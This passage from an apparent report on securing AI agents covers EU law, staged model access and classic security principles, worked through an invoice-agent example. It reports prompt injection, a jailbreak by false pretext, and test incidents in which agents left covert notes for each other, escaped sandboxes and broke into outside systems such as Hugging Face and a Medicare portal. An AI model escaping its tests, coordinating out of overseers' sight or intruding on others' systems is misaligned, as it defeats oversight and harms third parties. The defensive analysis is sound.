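If a company starts using a high-risk system before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An applicant-screening agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. Replacing the underlying model can change the agent's behaviour more than almost anything else, but it is unclear whether this would count as a significant design change.

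If the company using the invoice agent is in the EU, it must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with the agent, as must other organisations that deploy AI there. The July amendments softened this duty, which previously required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, with or without AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

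If the converter's supplier learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw in its software, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If a fix is ready the following Monday, the final report is due two weeks later. For a severe incident, the supplier has a month to submit the final report.

Manufacturers report through a single platform. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, confirms that the platform opened on the day the duty began. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that open-source software stewards, which are organisations that support freely available software, must report to the extent that they take part in developing a product.

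Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturing company must report on any machines it sells that contain software. It does not have to report on the converter, which it only uses, or on its invoice agent, which it does not sell. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) tells "all entities" to report, which is too broad.

The reporting rules suit ordinary software flaws better than they suit agents. If a product's model follows hidden instructions (prompt injection), the product's maker may have to report this as an exploited vulnerability. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, but prompt injection has no complete fix, so it is unclear when the 14 days would start. If an agent pays a bill twice and no attacker was involved, the maker does not have to report it, because it is not a security incident. The duty also may not apply when an agent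 breaks into someone else's system, because the maker's own product may be secure.

The Cyber Resilience Act's full product requirements take effect in December 2027. Under recital 77 of the AI Act, reproduced in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 77*, a maker of high-risk AI can then demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity duties by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. It must still meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

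| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Force | Effect on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Voluntary, unless a contract requires them | The company can use them as a checklist and in contracts |
| NIST's profile | Preliminary draft | Voluntary for most organisations | Optional guidance |
| NIST's overlays | Outline for predictive AI only | Not finished | None for agents |
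| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding for high-risk systems | Probably none |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Applies since 11 September 2026 | Binding for manufacturers | Covers the converter's supplier if it sells the software in the EU |
| Cyber Resilience Act, product rules | Apply from December 2027 | Binding for manufacturers | Will cover the same supplier |

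Article 15 has produced no penalties because nobody can have broken it yet. The reporting duties are about three months old, so it is too early to tell how strictly authorities will enforce them. The July amendments let the EU's AI Office inspect business premises and charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. But these powers mainly cover systems provided by the developer of the model they use, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

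### Staged access to models with strong cyber skills

Most of these rules concern the organisation that builds or uses a system, and do little about an attacker who uses a capable model against others. A developer can reduce this risk by first giving only a small group of vetted defenders access to a model's most dangerous capabilities, and giving the public access only later or with filters.

The aim is to give defenders a head start. If the converter's supplier gets access in March, finds a serious flaw and publishes a repair in April, customers have until the wider release in June to install it. The manufacturing company benefits without using the model, but only if it installs the repair. A customer that waits until July gains nothing and may be worse off, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw.

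Vetting is also difficult. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it worked for a security firm, so a user's own description of their work is poor evidence. A stricter check would confirm the organisation's identity and which systems it has permission to test. Such a check would favour large, well-known firms, although a small hospital may have more unprotected equipment than any of them.

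Defenders can also lose their head start when another developer releases a similarly capable model. In AISI's simulated corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack as often as the first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Restricting access to one model then does little unless the developers of similar models do the same. Staged access is still worthwhile when a few months are enough to fix the most widely used software, but it cannot work for models whose weights anyone can download.

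### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to run. For the manufacturing company, this moves nearly every protective task in-house.

| Task | Model on the developer's servers | Freely downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous requests | The developer can do it | The company has to install a filter |
| Watch for misuse | The developer can monitor accounts and close them | Only the company can see its use |
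| Correct a flaw in the model | The developer can update it for all customers | The company has to learn of the flaw and replace its copy |
| Keep contracts confidential | The text leaves the company's network | The text can stay inside |
| Keep behaviour stable | The developer may change or withdraw the model | The company can keep the version it tested |

The last two rows are good reasons to choose a downloaded model, and a careful company can make one as safe as a hosted model for paying invoices. Bank payment limits work the same way for both. The company only has to recognize that it is now responsible for the other tasks, including those a developer used to do without mentioning them.

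A criminal who downloads the model controls the software around it and will leave out the filters and logs. The remaining protections have to be at the companies, banks and public services that the criminal attacks.

### Defences outside AI systems

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, counts measures across society as further layers of defence. These include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to new threats. For example, a bank that delays unusual payments until it has phoned the customer reduces fraud whichever AI model wrote the scam email.

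Standards, laws and measures across society are less likely than an extra filter to share the agent's weaknesses. But they are expensive, and the organisation that pays for them often isn't the one that benefits. For example, a software supplier that reports an attack quickly mostly protects other firms.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to prevent further events. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in a package store. A reporting rule might not have covered those notes, but if OpenAI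 had recognised what it was seeing, an exchange between developers could have warned others to check their own package stores.

NIST plans to adapt its incident-response guide, SP 800-61, to AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The double payment, which most reporting rules don't cover, would fit best in Part B. NIST also wants to set up a group for organisations to compare experiences, and another on monitoring and containing capable agents. All of this is voluntary and still at the planning stage.

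Industrial control systems need stricter rules because their errors can have physical effects that can't be reversed, such as the release of a chemical. An AI system there might read sensor data and recommend maintenance, while separate, simple equipment stops the machine if the pressure gets too high, so the shutdown works even if an attacker controls the model. Operators also need to be able to run the plant by hand and to practise doing so. The agencies refer organisations that run these systems to CISA's principles for using AI in operational technology, which are guidance rather than law.

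The AI Act's July amendments narrow the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as one, provided that its failure creates no risk to health or safety. The amendments also remove machinery from the list of products whose safety components must meet the full high-risk rules, and leave AI requirements for machinery to further legislation. The narrower definition is reasonable for a maintenance-planning system that only makes suggestions, but it is riskier if staff gradually stop making their own inspections, because a missed warning can then lead to injury.

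### Low-risk tasks only

In the introduction to their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but also observed that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. They also recommended that several agents and a person agree before a high-stakes action is approved, so they evidently expected many organisations not to follow the main advice.

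Companies that sell agents treat riskier tasks as normal. OpenAI's guide for enterprises uses an invoice agent as an example, and Anthropic now lets a classifier replace most approval prompts for its programming agent by default. These examples show what developers expect customers to do, but they don't measure how many companies let agents pay bills unattended or how often those agents cause losses.

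The advice also depends on whether "low-risk" describes the task alone or the task within its environment. Paying invoices does not qualify on the first reading, however well the company limits the agent. The second reading, which fits the agencies' recommendation to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, may allow an agent that drafts payments for a clerk. The "non-sensitive" condition is still a problem, because even the drafting agent reads confidential contract prices. A company following the advice strictly would have to give the agent only the agreed price for each order.

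The agencies suggest a gradual approach, in which an organisation extends an agent's access in stages and withdraws it after failures. The manufacturing company could do it like this:

1. The agent processes copies of last year's invoices, and staff compare its results with what the company actually paid.
2. It drafts payments for new invoices, and a clerk sends them.
3. It pays up to 500 euros against an open purchase order without asking.

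At 200 invoices a day, 20 working days without an error in the drafts would cover 4,000 invoices. The company could then be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.075 per cent, or roughly one error a week. That might justify the third stage for small sums, but hardly for payments of 18,400 euros. It would also provide no evidence about fraudsters, who may wait until the agent can pay.

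### What a small company can do

A firm with ten employees can't do most of what the standards describe. NIST's overlays assume an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and the moderate baseline in place. The AI Act offers smaller firms simpler documentation and lower fines, but White & Case note that many substantive requirements stay the same.

Such a firm should first ask whether it needs an agent. The agencies recommend considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. If most suppliers can send invoices as structured data, ordinary software can match the amounts with purchase orders, and it will not follow instructions hidden in an invoice.

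If the firm still wants an agent, a few measures cost little and need no specialist:

- The agent drafts payments, and a person sends them.
- It has its own login, which can't change account numbers.
- The bank limits how much anyone can pay in a day.
- Someone reads the address for security warnings every working day and knows how to switch the agent off.

For most other protections, a small firm has to rely on its suppliers. It can ask whether the agent's permissions are narrow by default, how the supplier reports attacks to customers, and who bears the loss if the agent pays the wrong account. A small firm can rarely negotiate these terms, but it can choose a supplier that puts them in writing.

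## How far existing security engineering carries over

Most of the controls around the manufacturing company's agent are older than language models. Banks have long capped payments, and administrators have given programs separate logins for decades. Specialists still disagree about whether AI security is a branch of ordinary computer security or needs methods of its own. The answer affects whom the company hires and how far it can rely on controls that have worked elsewhere.

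### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's advice on how to do this safely. Guards and locked rooms can keep outsiders away, but the panel worried about a malicious user who had every right to log in and write programs. It recommended a reference monitor, a part of the system that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The monitor has to meet three conditions:

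- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Honeywell's operating system GCOS III failed these conditions. It ran most of its own code without the usual memory checks, even when acting for a user, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse.

The company's policy decision point can meet all three of Anderson's conditions, provided no other program holds the bank login. The model can't change the rules, every payment request goes through them, and they are short enough to test thoroughly. The model fails the last condition because nobody can completely analyse its billions of weights. By Anderson's standard, the company should not count the model as a security mechanism, however well it resists attacks.

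The policy decision point allowed the double payment because a reference monitor checks only whether the agent is authorized to pay a vendor, not whether the company owes the money.

### Eight principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) offered eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. All eight apply to the procurement agent, though none fits perfectly.

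| Principle | Use for the procurement agent | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple | A short program compares account numbers with the vendor records | The model is far too large to inspect |
| Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule permits it | The agent can email only addresses on file | Training a model to refuse requests teaches it what to exclude, not what to permit |
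| Complete mediation: check every access | The policy decision point checks every payment | Software can check each tool call, but not how each text influences the model |
| Open design: do not rely on keeping the design secret | A fraudster who knows the bank's payment limit still can't exceed it | Filters tend to fail more often when attackers know how they work |
| Separation of privilege: require two keys | The agent requests a large payment and Maria approves it | If a second agent approves it instead, both may make the same mistake |
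| Least privilege: grant only the access a task needs | The agent reads one vendor's contract | Nobody can list in advance what a disputed delivery will require |
| Least common mechanism: share as little as possible between users | The warehouse agent has its own login | Both agents may run on the same model, so one attack may work on both |
| Psychological acceptability: make protections easy to use correctly | The approval screen shows where the account number came from | People stop reading prompts that are easy to approve |

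The principles work well for the software around the model, and most of the difficulties in applying them come from the model itself. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates one principle, fail-safe defaults, with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in. A list of permitted email addresses follows the same principle, and if the company forgets an address, a message fails and somebody complains. But a model that has learned to refuse bad requests will probably comply with one its developer forgot, and nobody may notice.

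Saltzer and Schroeder called the principles warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one needs careful review but may still be acceptable. For example, the company can run two agents on the same model if the bank's payment limit holds even when both go wrong.

They also distinguished protection against attackers from features that prevent mistakes. A feature that users can deliberately bypass may still prevent accidents, but it has little value as protection. The agent's standing instructions fit this description. An instruction to check the account number will probably prevent many errors, but a fraudster's text may lead the model to ignore it.

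The labels in CaMeL and FIDES have a precedent. Saltzer and Schroeder described ADEPT, a system that recorded the classification of all the data used to create a file and gave the file the highest of those classifications. FIDES's secrecy labels follow much the same rule, although ADEPT did not have to deal with a model that chooses its own next step.

The work factor, an idea Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed from physical security, has become harder to apply. It compares the effort needed to break a protection with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities, which is plenty if the attacker has to type each one, but a computer that tries a million a second can get through them all in less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that nobody can reliably estimate the effort when an attacker has to search for an unknown error instead. AI makes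 such estimates go out of date quickly because it reduces the effort of searching.

### The case for continuity

In their 2026 guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners argue that AI security belongs within ordinary cyber security. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI systems are IT systems, because they run on software and hardware and communicate over networks.
2. They therefore face many of the same threats as other IT systems.
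3. Established security frameworks contain proven principles against those threats, such as defence in depth and identity management.

They conclude that organisations should handle AI security within these frameworks, not as a separate discipline. Their premises are true of the procurement agent. A thief can use its login key just as he could use a payroll program's, and an intruder can alter the PDF converter whether a model or a clerk reads the output.

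The argument justifies starting with the existing frameworks, but it does not show that they are complete, because "many of the same threats" does not mean all of them. The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents, that security tools for agents have gaps, and that the relevant standards are immature.

Continuity also has a practical advantage, because separate teams leave gaps. Suppose the company has an AI team that tests whether the model follows hidden instructions, and an IT security team that protects the mail server and the bank login. Each may assume that the other has checked the converter, which is ordinary software that supplies text to a model. The agencies point out that information flows continuously between AI and non-AI systems, so the work can't be divided cleanly. Gekker and colleagues likewise warn that attackers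 can easily get around a strong defence in one part of a system by going through another, and they want security standards to cover the connections between components.

### The case for a break

The opposing argument starts from what is unusual about models:

1. Nobody can write a complete specification of correct behaviour for a model.
2. Nobody can find a flaw in a model and correct it like a line of code.
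3. Attackers can use ordinary language, which has no fixed set of dangerous inputs.
4. A component that the company trusts may pursue ends that nobody intended.

If this is right, methods that depend on specifying behaviour, patching flaws, filtering input or trusting approved components will work less well for AI systems.

The lack of a specification is a serious problem for testing. The company can't define a "valid invoice" precisely enough to prove that the agent will always recognise one. But it can specify things that must never happen, such as a payment to an account that is not in the vendor records, and software can enforce those limits without a definition of good behaviour. Gekker and colleagues want engineers to prove mathematically that some of the surrounding software works as specified. Such proofs used to take so much labour that few engineers attempted them, but AI programming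 tools may reduce that labour and so help engineers meet Anderson's third condition for larger systems.

Some older systems also had flaws that patches could not fix. Anderson wrote in 1972 that local patches could not make an unsound operating system secure. He also thought that expert testers could find flaws by attacking a system, but could not show that it was secure even if every attack failed. He proposed redesigning the system around a small part that enforced security and that people could check. The company has done something similar by moving its payment rules out of the model. Its engineers can hope to understand and correct the policy decision point, as Anderson's could with the part that enforced security, but they also depend on a model that they can neither fully understand nor reliably correct.

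The point about ordinary language is the best argument that existing security engineering does not fully carry over. David C notes that SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which plants malicious code in web pages) and buffer overflows (which write data where a program does not expect it) all have remedies that separate data from instructions. Current language models have no such remedy, so he considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Engineers who expect a similar remedy may give an agent permissions that would be unsafe without one.

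He still thinks the history of SQL injection is a useful warning. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and it took about a decade of break-ins before safer defaults became common. Companies could repeat this pattern if they add language models to most of their applications before designing for prompt injection.

The risk that software will pursue unintended goals is newer to people who choose software than to people who isolate it. Companies usually treat a program as safe once they have checked its source and approved it. Gekker and colleagues warn that a model could develop its own objectives and work against the people who run it. A reference monitor's protection does not depend on the program's motives, so it is the same against a hostile agent as against a hostile user. But the monitor can't prevent harm that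 an agent does with permissions it needs.

Gekker and colleagues also argue that approaches borrowed from traditional software "may prove insufficient" for assets such as model weights. They propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would run a model without releasing its weights. Hardware security modules already protect cryptographic keys this way, but they contain fairly simple circuits, while a weight module would need something close to a full graphics processor. Cryptographers have also spent decades proving what a key module's outputs do not reveal. No comparable research exists for models, whose answers can help someone train a copy.

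Model weights are hard to protect partly because some governments would go to great lengths to steal them. Designs for secret weapons are hard to protect for the same reason. So even if ordinary company security can't protect weights from these governments, that doesn't show that AI needs a separate security discipline.

Both sides have an interest in their conclusions. One co-author of the paper co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for overseeing agents and would benefit if companies thought their existing tools were inadequate. The agencies promote several of the existing frameworks. In practice, the two positions are fairly close. Gekker and colleagues deny that AI security is simply an extension of cyber security, but they want to adapt proven approaches where possible and develop new ones only where risks specific to AI require them.

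### Testing both arguments on the failures of 2026

Ordinary security measures would probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, without anyone needing to know why an agent would want to leave its test environment. Read-only access to the package store would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to leave notes for one another. OpenAI could also have used a store with no internet connection and had staff copy approved packages onto it from another machine. The agents might still have taken over that store through unknown flaws, but they couldn't have used it to reach the internet. Staff could also have stopped the tests at the first alerts.

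The break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured tests are an even clearer case for continuity, because checking a configuration before use is routine.

The Medicare breach is a more mixed case. Ordinary web security would have closed the flaw in the portal, but that was Services Australia's job. A list of permitted websites might not have helped OpenAI, since an agent researching medical spending has a good reason to visit a public statistics page. Conventional intrusion detection, which looks for known attack patterns, might have caught the agent's commands, but an agent can improvise new patterns. The delay in warning the Australians was a failure of ordinary incident response.

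Established security practice helps less when a model misbehaves without breaching any security barrier. OpenAI's model for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed, although nobody had attacked it. Gekker and colleagues write that existing incident procedures cover some AI incidents, such as data leaks, but mostly leave out misaligned behaviour and attacks on a model's integrity. Organisations lack clear methods for detecting these problems, tracing their causes and fixing them.

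Some failures involve an old weakness in a new setting. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, writes that his researchers presented seven case studies of escapes from the sandboxes of popular programming tools. In these cases, trusted software outside the sandbox interacted with the restricted agent in ways that broke the intended boundary. Karliner concludes that the boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. The weakness resembles Hardy's confused deputy, except that here the agent supplies the input and the trusted software has the authority.

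Conventional controls could have prevented or limited most of the harm in these incidents, which supports the view that existing security engineering carries over to AI. But this evidence is biased, because once investigators know how a breach happened, they can usually name a control that would have stopped it. The best-documented cases also come from developers' tests and research, and involve agents that entered other organisations' systems. A company is less likely to discover an agent that makes bad decisions within its permissions than one that breaks into another system.

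### Is an agent just another insider?

Those who think existing security engineering carries over to AI can reply that security has always had to deal with unreliable people. Employees misunderstand instructions, believe fraudsters and sometimes steal. Companies can't fully specify employees' behaviour or make them impossible to fool, but they manage the risk by limiting access, requiring second signatures and conducting audits. The malicious user Anderson described already had legitimate access, and the agencies compare a compromised agent to an insider threat.

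The reply rebuts most of the case for breaking with existing security engineering. It shows that a company can use a component that is unpredictable, open to persuasion and possibly disloyal, as long as other controls limit what it can do. But those controls were designed for people, and an AI agent differs from an employee in several ways.

The most obvious difference between an AI agent and a human clerk is speed. A clerk who misreads a new discount rule might process 30 invoices before a colleague notices, while an agent working through a backlog could repeat the error on 4,000 overnight. Ordinary software can also fail this fast, as Knight Capital's did in 2012, but it follows fixed rules that engineers can inspect. An agent combines the speed of software with judgement as hard to predict as a person's. A monthly audit adequate for a clerk may therefore be far too infrequent for an agent.

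A second approval adds less protection when both approvers are AI agents that have learned from similar data. Gekker and colleagues explain that approval by two people works because they know different things and tend to make different mistakes. Two such agents may overlook the same problem or accept the same false invoice. Gekker and colleagues therefore advise against relying mainly on agents to check each other.

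Responsibility is also harder to assign. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore "the unit of accountability". An employee fits both parts of this definition, since a clerk who is authorised to order payments can be dismissed for ordering a false one. The company can give an agent its own login, but it can't deter the agent with dismissal or prosecution, so a person still has to answer for what it does.

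Existing identity systems are also designed for people who keep stable roles and use their access in fairly predictable ways. An agent may exist for ten minutes, work across several organisations and need different access for its next task.

In other respects, an agent is easier to control than an employee. The company can test it on thousands of old invoices before giving it any money, record every request it makes and give it a credential that expires after five minutes, which few employees would accept. Gekker and colleagues suggest letting an agent continue with provisional actions while a person reviews them, and reversing any that the person rejects. This suits changes to a draft but not payments, because the bank may be unable to get the money back.

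### Which controls, whose job and how much is enough

The dispute about continuity combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is which controls to use. Most of the controls the invoice agent needs already exist, including separate logins, payment limits, isolation and logs. NIST's overlays likewise add AI guidance to existing controls. The company also needs some newer measures, such as tests with adaptive prompt injections. Saltzer and Schroeder deliberately left accidental failures out of their definition of protection, so even a perfect application of their principles would not cover every error. To prevent the double payment, the company can borrow methods from safety engineering such as STPA, which was in use long before agents.

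Practical considerations favour making one team responsible for the whole system, as the NSA and its partners recommended in 2024, but that team also needs the right expertise. David C has found that many security professionals with web application experience misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like SQL injection. The company's existing security team should therefore include or consult someone who understands how models fail. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37 per cent of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment.

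Neither argument settles whether the controls are enough for the most capable systems. The evidence that established controls work comes mostly from defending against human attackers and ordinary software, and it often doesn't extend to the best-equipped states. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial testing service can fully simulate such a state, so a developer that passes the available tests still doesn't know whether its weights are safe from one. There is similar doubt about agents, because models broke into AISI's hardened network despite its many conventional defences, although nobody was responding to alerts.

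The manufacturing company can avoid part of this problem by choosing a model with no more hacking ability than the job requires. Such a model would be easier to contain but might also be easier to deceive, so the company would have to test its resistance to prompt injection separately.
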